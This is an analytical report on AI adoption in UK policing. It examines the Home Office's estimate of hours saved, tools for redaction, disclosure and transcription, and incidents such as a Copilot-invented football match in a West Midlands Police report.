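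Forces also start from different positions, as the Home Office acknowledges in its footnote. A force that already has good redaction software will gain less from the new money than one that still blurs faces by hand. Sir Andy Marsh told a Public Accounts Committee hearing in November 2025 that the number of forces with text redaction tools had risen from 15 to 35 in a year. If the Home Office measures progress from before that expansion, the promised hours will include some that forces had already saved.

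The main reason to think the estimate is too low is that AI keeps improving. The pilots ran before the white paper came out in January 2026, so their average reflects the prices and abilities of older models. A pound spent on AI should buy considerably more by 2028, and newer models can do work that the pilots didn't include.

The technology looks capable of freeing six million hours a year, and possibly more, but adoption by police forces is more doubtful. The National Audit Office found that body-worn cameras took 13 years to get from trials to every force. Video calls with people reporting non-emergency incidents did well in a 2023 trial in Dorset, but only six forces were using them two years later.

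### From hours to officers on the street

Chief constables decide what to do with the freed time, so even with a correct estimate of hours, the public couldn't work out how many more officers they will see. The Home Office gives the chiefs' discretion as one reason why it can't forecast the benefits precisely. A chief could use the time for patrols or a backlog of investigations, or could instead cut overtime or leave vacancies unfilled.

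Until this year, forces received part of their grant on condition that they kept up officer numbers, so those short of money cut civilian staff and moved officers into desk jobs. According to evidence given to the Public Accounts Committee, this cost at least £55 million a year. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* record that the government abolished the headcount targets from 1 April 2026 and set aside £363 million for neighbourhood policing in 2026-27. The government expects forces to move officers into neighbourhood teams from jobs that don't need police powers.

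The new grant makes it more likely that officers will spend the freed time on the streets. But ending the headcount targets also makes it easier for a chief to use the saving to cut spending instead. Forces drew £276 million from their reserves in 2024-25 to help balance their budgets. For a small force like Warwickshire, an average share of the promised saving is equivalent to about 24 officers, and a chief facing a deficit might recruit 24 fewer. The Home Office could then truthfully report that AI had saved the hours, although local people would see no extra police.

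### Earlier promises of millions of hours

RUSI noted in its commentary on PoliceAI that the government had made similar projections before. The best-known figure comes from the *Policing Productivity Review* (2023), which the National Police Chiefs' Council set up at the Home Secretary's request. The review estimated that its recommendations could together free about 38 million hours over five years. It called this "the equivalent of another police officer uplift", a reference to the 20,000 extra officers the government had recently funded.

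The comparison with 20,000 officers was misleading. Thirty-eight million hours over five years is 7.6 million hours a year, which is the work of 3,800 officers at 2,000 hours a year each. The figure comes close to 20,000 only if five years of savings are compared with one year of officers' work.

The UK government then made the mistake worse in its *Policing Productivity Review Government Response*, published in April 2024, which claimed that the reviewers had found a potential saving of 38 million hours "every year", five times the actual estimate. It repeated this in a statement to Parliament. That September, according to Jacques (2024) in *Improving productivity could create equivalent of 30,000 more police officers and staff*, the reviewers raised their own figure to as much as 60 million hours over five years. They equated this to about 30,000 officers and staff, but on an annual basis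 it would be 6,000.

The white paper avoids this error by comparing one year's hours with one year's work. Its claim is still ambitious, because AI and automation are supposed to save almost 80% of the hours the reviewers first expected from their whole programme, which also covered mental health calls, sickness absence and the rules for recording crime. Changes to mental health calls and crime recording were already freeing over a million hours in 2023, and they involved deciding which work the police should do at all.

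Nobody knows how many of the 38 million hours the police saved, because the Home Office carried out parts of the Review but didn't track overall progress. The National Audit Office concluded that the potential benefits had not yet materialised. The Review also didn't get a fair test, because the Treasury withdrew most of the money for police productivity after the 2024 election. The previous government had promised £234 million over four years, but only the first year's £55.5 million was kept. An earlier scheme, the Police Transformation Programme, had cost £373 million by 2019-20 and brought reported benefits of £112 million, against a target of £413 million.

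The government is also running a separate police efficiency programme, which may lead to double counting. Mahmood told MPs before the white paper that this programme would save £354 million and free "millions of officer hours by 2029", according to Westminster Brief's *Police efficiency*. In the HM Treasury document, the government puts the programme's target at "thousands of officer hours" and treats the AI savings as additional. But the National Audit Office lists AI and automation among the programme's sources of savings. Unless the Home Office assigns each tool to one programme, it could count the same hour twice.

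### How to test the claim

The official productivity statistics can't show whether the police are saving time. Dame Antonia Romeo, then the Home Office's most senior official, told the Public Accounts Committee hearing that the Office for National Statistics assumes police output equals input, so measured productivity, which is output divided by input, is always one. Another official said the Home Office was setting a baseline that year, from which it would track the hours freed by redaction and AI. The College has issued guidance on measuring such benefits, but forces don't have to follow it, so their figures may not be comparable.

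To test the claim well, researchers could start before the tools arrive and compare how long the same kinds of case take in forces piloting the evidence tools and in forces still waiting for them. They would time each case from the arrival of the evidence to a file that prosecutors accept, including all checking and correction. Multiplying the difference in time per case by the number of cases would give a total to compare with the six million hours. The comparison would be stronger if PoliceAI chose at random which forces got the tools first, instead of taking volunteers.

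Testing the claim about officers also requires measuring where the saved time goes. Officers and staff already report how they spend their working time in a Police Activity Survey, which the *Policing Productivity Review* recommended running every six months in all forces. If time spent on paperwork fell in the teams with the new tools, and time spent on patrols or investigations rose by a similar amount, ministers would have good evidence for the figure of 3,000 officers. The change would be hard to detect across a whole force, because random variation between surveys could easily hide a shift of 2%.

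The government has accepted part of the case for better measurement. After the committee published *Increasing police productivity* (2026) in January, ministers agreed to develop a productivity measure for individual forces and to tell the committee by July which indicators they would use. The Home Office's permanent secretary wrote to the committee about the report on 30 July. The committee had also asked for an update within six months on how the department was speeding up adoption of new technology. The government agreed to provide one, but set a target date of July 2027. PoliceAI plans to extend the evidence tools to every force that year.

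## AI for case files, disclosure and redaction

Before the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to charge someone with a serious offence, the police have to send it a case file. The file contains the statements, transcripts, video and forms that make up the evidence, and lists of material the police don't intend to use. PoliceAI is concentrating on preparing these files in its first year, and the Home Office based most of its estimate of the hours AI will free on tools that redact and sort them.

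Take a fight outside a pub that leaves one man with a broken jaw. The police arrest a suspect, seize his phone, and collect CCTV from four nearby premises and body-worn video from the officers who attended. The suspect says he acted in self-defence. His phone holds 40,000 messages, and one of them is a threat that the injured man sent him that afternoon. Software can help to find it, and can do part of most other jobs on the file:

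| Job | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Digital evidence | Search messages for keywords, watch CCTV | Rank messages by likely relevance, find people and vehicles in footage |
| Interviews and statements | Listen back and type, book a translator | Draft a transcript, translation or statement |
| Crime recording | Choose an offence category, type the same details into several systems | Suggest a category, copy the details across |
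| Case file | Read the evidence, summarise it, check the forms | Draft the summary, point out missing documents |
| Disclosure | Read the unused material and describe it on a schedule | Flag items that may help the defence, draft the descriptions |
| Redaction | Mask faces, number plates and names | Detect and blur or mute them |

Most forces already use AI to redact text. The tools for disclosure and case summaries are still at the pilot stage.

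### Searching the phone and the CCTV

A keyword search of the phone finds only the words the investigator thought of, and people who threaten each other rarely use the word "threat". A language model can search by meaning. It converts each message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a search for threats can bring up "you're getting it tonight". It can also score every message for relevance, so that the investigator starts with the highest-scoring ones. Police call this triage. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with Palantir, an American data analysis company, that will let investigators use AI on data extracted from phones.

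Video search software looks for people and vehicles in the footage and records when each appears, often with details such as the colour of a jacket. The investigator searches this index and watches the clips it brings up.

The government's favourite example of such a search is a kidnapping case in which, according to the Home Office, AI got through 800 hours of footage in three hours and led to an early guilty plea. Even at eight times normal speed, one person would have needed 100 hours to watch it all, so people presumably saw only the clips the software picked out.

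The Home Office didn't name the force or the software, or describe what investigators were looking for. A white van with a known number plate is far easier to find than a man in dark clothes at night. The Home Office also didn't report who checked the clips, how many were false matches, whether the three hours included the checking, or whether anyone checked a sample of the footage the software didn't flag.

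The speed is believable. Arroyo (2024), in *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police*, describes another kidnapping, in which police searched 1,200 hours of video and identified the suspect in under an hour. That account comes from BriefCam, the company that sells the software, and nothing links it to the Home Office's case. The guilty plea suggests the clips were strong evidence, but it also meant no trial examined how the police had found them or what else was in the footage. In the pub case, a search for the suspect's red jacket would find plenty of clips of him, but it might miss footage from the camera across the road that shows the other man picking up a bottle.

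### Transcripts, translations and statements

Speech recognition software splits a recording into fractions of a second, measures the sound frequencies in each, and predicts the most likely words using patterns learned from many hours of transcribed speech. Developers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An hour of conversation contains roughly 9,000 words, so an error rate of 5% means about 450 mistakes. The rate counts a missing "um" the same as a missing "not", even though dropping the "not" from "I did not hit him first" turns a denial into a confession.

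The Home Office credits one transcription tool with saving over 33,000 investigator hours. The tool is part of the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme, which gives forces access to time-saving software. At 1,800 working hours a year, the saving equals a year's work for about 18 officers. However, the figure is a running total, and the white paper doesn't state when the count began, how many recordings the tool transcribed or whether anyone subtracted the time spent correcting its transcripts. A large saving is still plausible because transcribing by hand is slow.

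The Home Office's launch example for translation was a case in which AI "instantly" translated half a million e-books' worth of data, leading to the arrest of an organised crime gang. A rough translation is good enough for finding leads, because an interpreter can check the few passages that turn out to matter. The Home Office accepts that translated evidence must meet a higher standard to stand up in court.

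AI has also been used to draft witness statements from interviews, which is harder than transcribing them. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) is an independent study of the first version of the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA) at Hertfordshire Constabulary. Officers there interview some victims of domestic abuse by video link when the case isn't urgent. ADA transcribes the audio and, two or three minutes after the interview, produces a draft witness statement, a risk assessment form and handover notes. The officer checks the draft and agrees a final version with the victim, who signs it electronically.

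The two Open University researchers interviewed users, compared ADA's writing with statements written without AI, and analysed data on how long the process took. ADA made few spelling or grammatical errors, but it described incidents without a clear context or narrative, left things out and invented some details. It also used an academic style and words that witnesses don't normally use. That is a serious fault in a witness statement, which should be in the witness's own words, including swearing, which most transcription tools automatically remove. If a statement contains a phrase that the victim never used, a defence barrister can ask her about it in court, and a sound case may fail because she seems unreliable.

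ADA helped officers who found statements difficult to write, but experienced officers wrote better ones without it. Extra checking used up some of the time saved. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the pilot hadn't yet shown whether the idea worked, and expected better results from a second version. They were probably right about the second version, because language models have improved greatly since their March 2025 report. But even a better model can't detect a bruise or a gesture from audio, so an officer will have to add whatever the audio doesn't contain.

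Essex Police has started with less risky material in its test of Draft One, a tool from the American company Axon that drafts reports from body-worn video audio. According to the Essex *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026), by June the force had worked extensively with the CPS and was using the tool only on material that officers had produced themselves. The committee advised further testing before the force uses it for victims' and witnesses' statements.

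### Recording the crime and building the file

Someone also has to record the fight on the force's systems and give it an offence category. A language model can read the officer's description and suggest a category. The Home Office lists "crime data integrity tools" among PoliceAI's first-year priorities, but it hasn't published a separate estimate of the time they would save.

Robotic process automation, which is software, not a physical robot, handles the copying. It follows fixed rules, such as "if the surname, date of birth and postcode match, combine the two records", and doesn't learn. It therefore can't invent a fact as a language model can, but it may stop working when someone redesigns a form, and it will miss a match if one record has a misspelt surname.

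The Home Office has spent £10.1 million helping 27 forces with this automation, or about £374,000 each, and wants every force to run it without further support by the end of the Parliament. In the white paper, it claims that the software does the work of ten officers for the cost of one and that the programme already saves more than it costs, but it doesn't publish the "benefits data" it cites. Part of the ratio comes from running time, because software can run for all 168 hours of the week, about four and a half times as long as an officer working five 7.5-hour shifts. For simple copying, it could possibly reach ten times if it were also faster or cheaper than the officer and there were enough records to process overnight.

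Police are developing AI assistants that summarise evidence and check whether case files are complete. One project, supported by the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's fund, used freely available language models on the police's own systems, so that sensitive evidence never left them. The team estimated that "with further development" the tool could halve the time officers spend preparing case files, according to Science & Technology in Policing. The team has since tried it with another force, Derbyshire Constabulary. Science & Technology in Policing lists confirming the productivity gains in operational use among the project's next steps, so the 50% figure is still a forecast. Better evidence may come from the College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, a productivity study with Greater Manchester Police, British Transport Police and the consultancy Crest Advisory.

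Checking a file for completeness looks safer than summarising it. If the software reports that a medical statement is missing, the officer can confirm it in seconds. But if a summary leaves out a threat on the suspect's phone, the officer will notice only by going back to the messages, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

### Redaction and the 990,000 hours

The body-worn video from the pub shows bystanders, parked cars and perhaps a woman giving her address. Officers have to remove these details if the case doesn't need them. They take nine hours on average to redact about an hour of video, according to *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing*, a case study by the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office technology unit.

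Redaction software detects faces and number plates, tracks them between frames and blurs them. It can also use a transcript to find and mute spoken names and addresses. An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames. If the software recognised a bystander's face in 99.9% of them, 90 frames would still show it, and one clear frame can be enough to identify someone. Tracking catches many of these missed frames, but an officer should still watch the result. Watching it at normal speed takes an hour, so with a full check the software could save at most eight of the nine hours.

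The Home Office estimates that good tools could save up to 60% of the time, which would cut the nine hours to as little as 3.6. The technology unit interviewed teams in 16 forces, went through their redaction process with them and measured how long it took. It also reviewed the speed and accuracy of six commercial products in demonstrations, after earlier work had found a trade-off between the two. According to footnote 77 of the white paper, the 60% comes from comparing current practice in several forces with redaction of the same footage using better tools and an "optimised" process.

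The Home Office then applied the saving to investigations whose files went to the CPS for a charging decision, and arrived at 11,000 officer days a month. The rest is arithmetic:

- 11,000 days of 7.5 hours are 82,500 hours a month, or 990,000 hours a year. In June the Home Office rounded this to a million.
- An officer works 20 shifts a month, so 11,000 days equal the work of 550 constables.
- If 990,000 hours are 60% of the total, officers now spend about 1.65 million hours a year on this work. At nine hours for each hour of video, they redact about 183,000 hours of footage.

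This saving is the best documented in the plan and would provide about a sixth of the promised six million hours. Comparing two ways of redacting the same footage is a sensible test. But 60% is the upper limit, and some of the saving comes from a more efficient process that forces could adopt without new software. If the average saving were 30%, the total would be 495,000 hours. However, the Home Office left out cases that officers redact but never send to the CPS, so it may have underestimated the work that the tools could shorten.

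Changing the rules could save time for less money than software. Jonathan Fisher KC, a barrister who reviewed disclosure for the government, suggested considering a "data bubble" in which police could send prosecutors unredacted files for a charging decision. In the government's July reply, *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the Home Office objected that this would require unprecedented changes to data protection, human rights and privacy law. The government is instead looking for ways to avoid wasted redaction.

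Its analysis of case files traced much of the burden to a 2020 rule under which certain kinds of unused material count as likely to help the defence unless someone shows otherwise. Police therefore prepare and redact this material early, often for cases that never reach trial. Two pilots, one in the South East and one in Merseyside and Cheshire, are testing a narrower approach. Early signs from Merseyside and Cheshire are that it saves police and prosecutors time. If the approach spreads, police would be better off, even though the software would save fewer than 990,000 hours because there would be less footage to redact.

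### Disclosure and the message nobody read

Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or assisting the defence. A threat found on the suspect's phone, for example, must be disclosed if it meets this test, even if it doesn't help the prosecution. A disclosure officer examines what the police have collected and lists the relevant items they don't plan to use. Ordinary items go on one schedule, which the defence normally receives, and sensitive items go on another. The officer alerts the prosecutor to anything that may meet the legal test.

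Parliament passed the Act after repeated disclosure failures had contributed to wrongful convictions. A jury may convict a man who was defending himself if nobody finds the threat. If it is found only during the trial, the case may collapse after the man with the broken jaw has waited for it to reach court.

On the day they published the white paper, ministers promised to modernise disclosure, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026). In July they accepted 35 of Fisher's 45 recommendations, Police Professional's *Home Office backs AI-assisted disclosure reforms to reduce police bureaucracy* (2026) reports. Most importantly, the Home Office will amend the code of practice under the 1996 Act to make clear that police and prosecutors may use technology to identify relevant and disclosable material, and that they have no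 duty to review every item by hand.

The law firm Peters & Peters described this as the first official approval for prosecutors to identify such material "without any human review". The Home Office says that technology is an aid and can't replace legal duties or professional judgement. The two descriptions are compatible because a person is still supposed to decide on the messages that the software flags, but nobody has to open the ones it sets aside.

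How much that matters depends on the software's recall, the share of important items it finds. If 20 of the 40,000 messages would help the defence, a tool with 95% recall would find 19 on average and miss one, which could be the threat. The police can check a random sample of the discarded messages, but this can't rule out a missed one. If an officer reads 1,000 of 38,000 discarded messages and finds nothing important, the police can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the discarded messages are important, which could still be more than 100.

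People miss things too. At five seconds a message, reading all 40,000 would take an officer more than 55 hours, and few officers would be as alert at the end as at the start. Many would search by keyword instead, which could miss the threat. The government notes that the quality of schedules already varies significantly between forces. A well-tested tool could easily do better than this. The case for allowing AI into disclosure is strong, but the defence has to be able to find out how the search was done.

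Fisher wanted prosecutors to describe the technology, and the steps taken to check its quality, in the document that sets out their approach to disclosure. The government agrees in principle but still has to settle the details. Fisher also wanted the defence to receive the document at least seven days before the hearing at which the defendant enters a plea. The government thinks a pilot is the best way to test this, and is waiting for decisions on wider court reform. Police could therefore get clear permission to rely on software before prosecutors have a firm deadline for telling the defence about it. The defence will be able to object to the method, but Fisher recommends requiring it to do so as early as possible and to link the objection to its own statement of the case.

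Fisher also proposed that an officer certify that the software was set up correctly and used competently. Police and other agencies objected, and the government now prefers to rely on checks by the whole organisation. The objection has some merit, since a detective can't vouch for how a commercial language model works. But someone on the case chose the search instructions and the score below which messages went unread. That person could reasonably certify that those choices were sensible, which a national test of the product won't show.

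The schedules may also change. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended AI summaries of the listed items if pilots succeed and an evaluation is positive. The government plans to introduce them gradually, with human oversight. A good summary would help the defence, because "message from the injured man threatening the suspect" is much more useful than "phone download". For very large collections, the government will also allow schedules built from metadata, such as each message's sender and date, alongside written descriptions. These schedules are quick to produce, but the threat would be one line among thousands.

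Another proposal would let police skip the full schedule before charge if they expect a guilty plea and the prosecutor agrees. They would have to complete it if the defendant later pleaded not guilty. This would save a lot of needless work in straightforward cases. Combined with AI triage, it could also mean that a suspect pleads guilty based on the clips the software found, before anyone has listed the material it set aside.

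The Home Office has developed a procedure with police chiefs and the CPS for using AI in investigations, which it presents as a safeguard. It promises to build on this with a protocol covering testing, record-keeping and bias, which defence lawyers and judges will help to write. A new forum is to agree how to measure the tools' accuracy, but officials must first identify which existing groups do similar work.

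Good records will matter most when somebody challenges a case. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne lists questions that a defence lawyer might ask, including what information the AI received, what it produced and whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence. A force that saves only the finished document won't be able to answer these questions. Thorne warns that asking the model to explain its output can't replace a record, because the explanation may also be made up.

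### The pilots in up to ten forces

PoliceAI's pilots of the evidence tools run until March 2027, and no results seem to have been published by 5 December 2026. The tools are due to reach every force in 2027, which leaves PoliceAI at most nine months after the pilots to evaluate them, fix any faults and equip the remaining forces.

In June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that several forces had begun using commercial AI for court statements and similar work before anyone had fully assessed it, and had been told to stop. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, says the work included documents for disclosure. The pause is awkward for PoliceAI but also encouraging, because it shows the centre will tell forces to slow down even though it can't compel them. Demand will probably keep growing. In *LLM Evaluation*,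 Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) expect the national rollout to speed up the adoption of language models, which forces were already using at several stages of the criminal justice process.

The pilots can measure hours saved more easily than missed evidence, because nobody knows about a message that neither the software nor the officer found. PoliceAI could test for missed evidence by running the tools on closed cases in which a decisive item came to light late, and by giving the same material to experienced disclosure officers who don't know the outcome. It could then publish how many of those items the software and the officers each missed.

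## When AI put false information into police work

Police officers and staff were using general-purpose chatbots before PoliceAI began its pilots. In January 2026, twelve days before the white paper came out, the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that one of his force's reports cited a football match that never took place, and that the false information came from Microsoft Copilot. Disciplinary investigations into the error continue. In June, Derbyshire Constabulary confirmed a criminal investigation into an allegation, so far unproven, that an officer had used AI to create evidence.

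### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. Birmingham's safety advisory group is a forum where the council, event organisers and other bodies discuss the risks of public events. On 16 October, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, the group advised Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters any tickets.

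After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to meet again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and asked the police to put their intelligence in writing. In its report, the force said Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

Mahmood had asked Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the force's advice. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies in the force's written report. Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a falsehood that a language model presents as fact. According to Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*,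 the match went into the report without further checks. Some of the report's contents had also not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for match intelligence played no part in preparing the report.

The false match can't fully explain the ban, because the group had already advised it on 16 October. Cooke reviewed a recording of that day's police briefing and found none of the written report's inaccuracies in it. He thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation, but he doesn't say when the Copilot search took place.

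Most of the other errors concern disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, although it had recorded about 2,000 and Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. It also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors about one person in the water, a Maccabi supporter whom a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, which gave too much weight to evidence against the Maccabi fans.

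Copilot may have contributed to more of this than Cooke knew. In February the Home Affairs Committee said it had seen confidential evidence about the origin of some of the force's key claims. Harris (2026) reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that Copilot had produced further inaccurate evidence. But the officers also had a better figure for the Dutch deployment in their own files and didn't use it.

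### Three explanations in six weeks

The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* records that Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first told the committee on 1 December 2025 that the reference to the West Ham match came from "some social media scraping", the automated collection of posts. On 6 January he said the force had not used AI, which he had also told the inspectors. The Spectator's political diarist, Steerpike, quotes his new explanation, "one individual doing one Google search".

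On 14 January, Guildford wrote to the committee's chair that the match came from Copilot. He apologised and said he had honestly believed the Google explanation because that was what he had been advised. Cooke's findings came out later that day, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

Mahmood then told the Commons that Guildford "no longer has my confidence", as AP's *UK government urges police official to quit* reports, but only the local police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, could dismiss him. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026) records that she promised that day to restore the Home Secretary's power to dismiss chief constables. The white paper included this proposal. Guildford stepped down later in January. He left with almost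 £60,000, according to Wood's *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (2026).

The IOPC (Independent Office for Police Conduct), which investigates serious allegations against the police, also opened an investigation in January. In August it told Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member that it was investigating them for possible gross misconduct, which can lead to dismissal. Two other senior officers face the lesser allegation of misconduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

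### How a language model invents a match

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it assigns high probabilities to the words that actually come next in a huge collection of text. The model picks up many facts this way, but it has no table of fixtures where it could look up a match and find that it isn't listed.

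A typical answer to a question about Maccabi's last match in the UK names an opponent, a competition and a date. A model that lacks the fact may still generate such details because they are likely in an answer of that kind. Some details of the false match were true. West Ham did play at home on 9 November 2023, but against the Greek club Olympiacos in the Europa League. Maccabi were in the Europa Conference League that season, as the report stated. Cooke doesn't give the wording of the search, so it isn't clear how Copilot combined these details.

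Training can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well learns to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and the model would score higher by answering "I don't know".

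Copilot can search the web before it answers, which helps if it finds a page with the right information. But a language model still writes the answer, and it may merge details from two pages or invent something to fill a gap between them. Links under the answer can make it look verified, even if none of the linked pages mentions the match.

### Why a colleague may not notice

Copilot's false match came with an opponent, a competition and an exact date, details that usually mean somebody has looked it up. It lacked the signs people often leave when they make things up or write in a hurry, such as a vague date or a missing name. Guildford said the document was eight or nine pages long, and a reader who doesn't know which sentence came from a chatbot has no particular reason to check that one.

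Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If three people each had an independent, even chance of spotting an error, it would get past all of them one time in eight. But if all three only ask whether a sentence sounds right, they will tend to miss the same errors. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because people seldom check claims that support what they already believe. The West Midlands report contained false information despite approval from the most senior level of the force.

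Someone could have caught the error by looking up West Ham's results for November 2023, which would have taken about a minute.

### The Derbyshire investigations

Derbyshire Constabulary is investigating one of its officers on suspicion of perverting the course of justice, a serious offence that requires intent. It removed the officer from frontline duties over the alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". When Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) appeared on 15 June, the force had made no arrests and had not described the suspected misconduct in detail. Its statement could cover anything from an AI summary of genuine interviews to an invented witness account. People inside the force had raised concerns about the officer, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create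 Fake Evidence* (2026), though the "fake evidence" in that headline goes further than the force's statement.

Irish Legal News' *England* reports more specific allegations from unnamed sources, who say the detective used a chatbot to write case summaries for prosecutors and victim impact statements, in which victims describe how a crime has affected them. He allegedly prompted it to write them in a way that would get the result he wanted. Police Professional reported in August that the paperwork was allegedly meant to influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions were under review. Those convictions may still be sound, since a jury may have heard plenty of evidence that the officer didn't handle.

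The CPS has contacted defence teams and courts whose cases may be affected. The officer had been suspended by mid-October, and the case was still under investigation on 22 October, according to Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026).

The IOPC is separately investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for possible gross misconduct. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot to assess risks, make policy decisions and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive information about cases. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, but forbidden officers to enter operational, sensitive or personal data. It reviewed the detective's use of AI and referred the case to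 the IOPC on 23 June. The IOPC has made no finding. The detective is probably not the officer under criminal investigation, but only an anonymous blog, 0dev's *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, states this outright.

### Which controls would have worked

Staff in the West Midlands failed to check a false statement. The Derbyshire officer is suspected of deliberately misusing AI, which is harder to prevent because the person misusing it may also be the one who should check its output.

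| Control | West Midlands error | Derbyshire criminal allegation | Adopted since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check claims against their sources | Would have caught it | Could catch invented content, if someone else did the checking | Recommended nationally for intelligence work |
| Log prompts and answers | Would have shown which claim to check | Could reveal what the officer asked for | Planned protocol for investigations covers record-keeping |
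| Allow only approved tools | Little help, since approved tools also make mistakes | Some help, if the tool also keeps a log | Some uses banned or paused |

West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban is understandable but addresses only part of the problem. A false claim from social media could also have entered the report, and the seven other inaccuracies got through too. The ban is also hard to apply consistently, because search engines such as Google now put AI-written answers above their ordinary results. Sending every claim through the intelligence unit, with its source attached, would protect the force better.

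Logs are more useful for deliberate misuse. A case summary written to mislead can look just like an honest one, but a logged instruction to make the evidence sound stronger is much harder to explain away. Logs would also let the CPS work out which cases an officer's AI use had affected, and give defence lawyers something to examine. Guildford could have used them to check how the match got into the report before he answered MPs. But somebody has to read the logs, and they won't contain anything an officer typed into a chatbot on a personal phone. To check victims' statements, a supervisor could compare a sample with the recordings or ask the victims whether the words are theirs.

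The IOPC is investigating a Derbyshire detective who allegedly used an approved tool for a forbidden purpose, possibly for more than a year, before the force referred the case. If the allegations are true, approving the tool was not enough to prevent its misuse. Software that blocked names and case numbers, or regular checks of the logs, might have exposed this earlier.

### The national response

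On 23 January, three days before the white paper, Jones answered a parliamentary question about what Guildford's letter meant for government policy. In her answer, on Parallel Parliament's *Craig Guildford* (2026) page, she acknowledged that West Midlands Police had used AI "in generating fictitious data". The government's most specific response since then is PoliceAI's centre of expertise for Copilot. Teaching officers how to use a product they already have makes sense, but training won't stop someone who intends to misuse it.

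Police leaders reacted more firmly to AI in court work, pausing AI-written court statements and similar work over concerns about accuracy, accountability and provenance (where each piece of information came from). The pause may be difficult to maintain. In September, Bisknell (2026) reported in *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI* that the local policing boss believed the county's cash-strapped force had no choice but to use AI to meet demand.

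The inspectorate published its full report on safety advisory groups the same month. It recommended that the College of Policing update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI, and that chief constables set up robust quality checks for intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. The College doesn't seem to have published the new guidance by 5 December.

The inspectorate also told the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, to revise the guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026. Members would have to declare any use of AI, and a person would have to verify the output. If the West Midlands report had included such a declaration, the group could have asked where the West Ham match came from.

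## AI chatbots and call handling for non-emergency contact

People who contact the police about a non-urgent matter increasingly deal with software before they reach a person. Several forces have chatbots on their websites, and in August 2026 the Home Office launched a system that sorts calls to the non-emergency number, 101, before callers join the queue. Both could leave staff more time for people who need the police, but they could also turn away someone in danger who has described only a minor problem. No force seems to have published figures on how often that happens.

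### 999 and 101

999 is for emergencies, such as a serious crime or a threat to life, and 101 is for other police matters, such as reporting a theft the next day or asking for advice. The College of Policing counted over 12.5 million 999 calls and over 19.5 million 101 calls in the year to March 2024. About a fifth of 101 calls should go to another organisation, such as the local council or the NHS, according to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*.

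The government wants forces to answer 90% of 999 calls within ten seconds. Sussex Police answered over 98% within that time in the year to July 2026, according to V2 Radio, but a third of forces miss the target, according to Police Professional's *Staffordshire Police 999 response rated inadequate again* (2026).

Waits on 101 depend heavily on where the caller lives. In the three years to November 2025, Devon and Cornwall Police (2025) left 166,587 of 678,938 calls unanswered, about a quarter, and took over nine minutes on average to answer. Neighbouring Dorset Police (2025) left 7% unanswered and took 87 seconds on average. In Staffordshire, callers abandoned almost one in five 101 calls in the year to March 2026. Forces can improve a lot, as Surrey did when it cut its abandonment rate from 36% to 7%, according to Police Professional's *Surrey Police makes ‘significant progress’ in responding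 to calls for service*.

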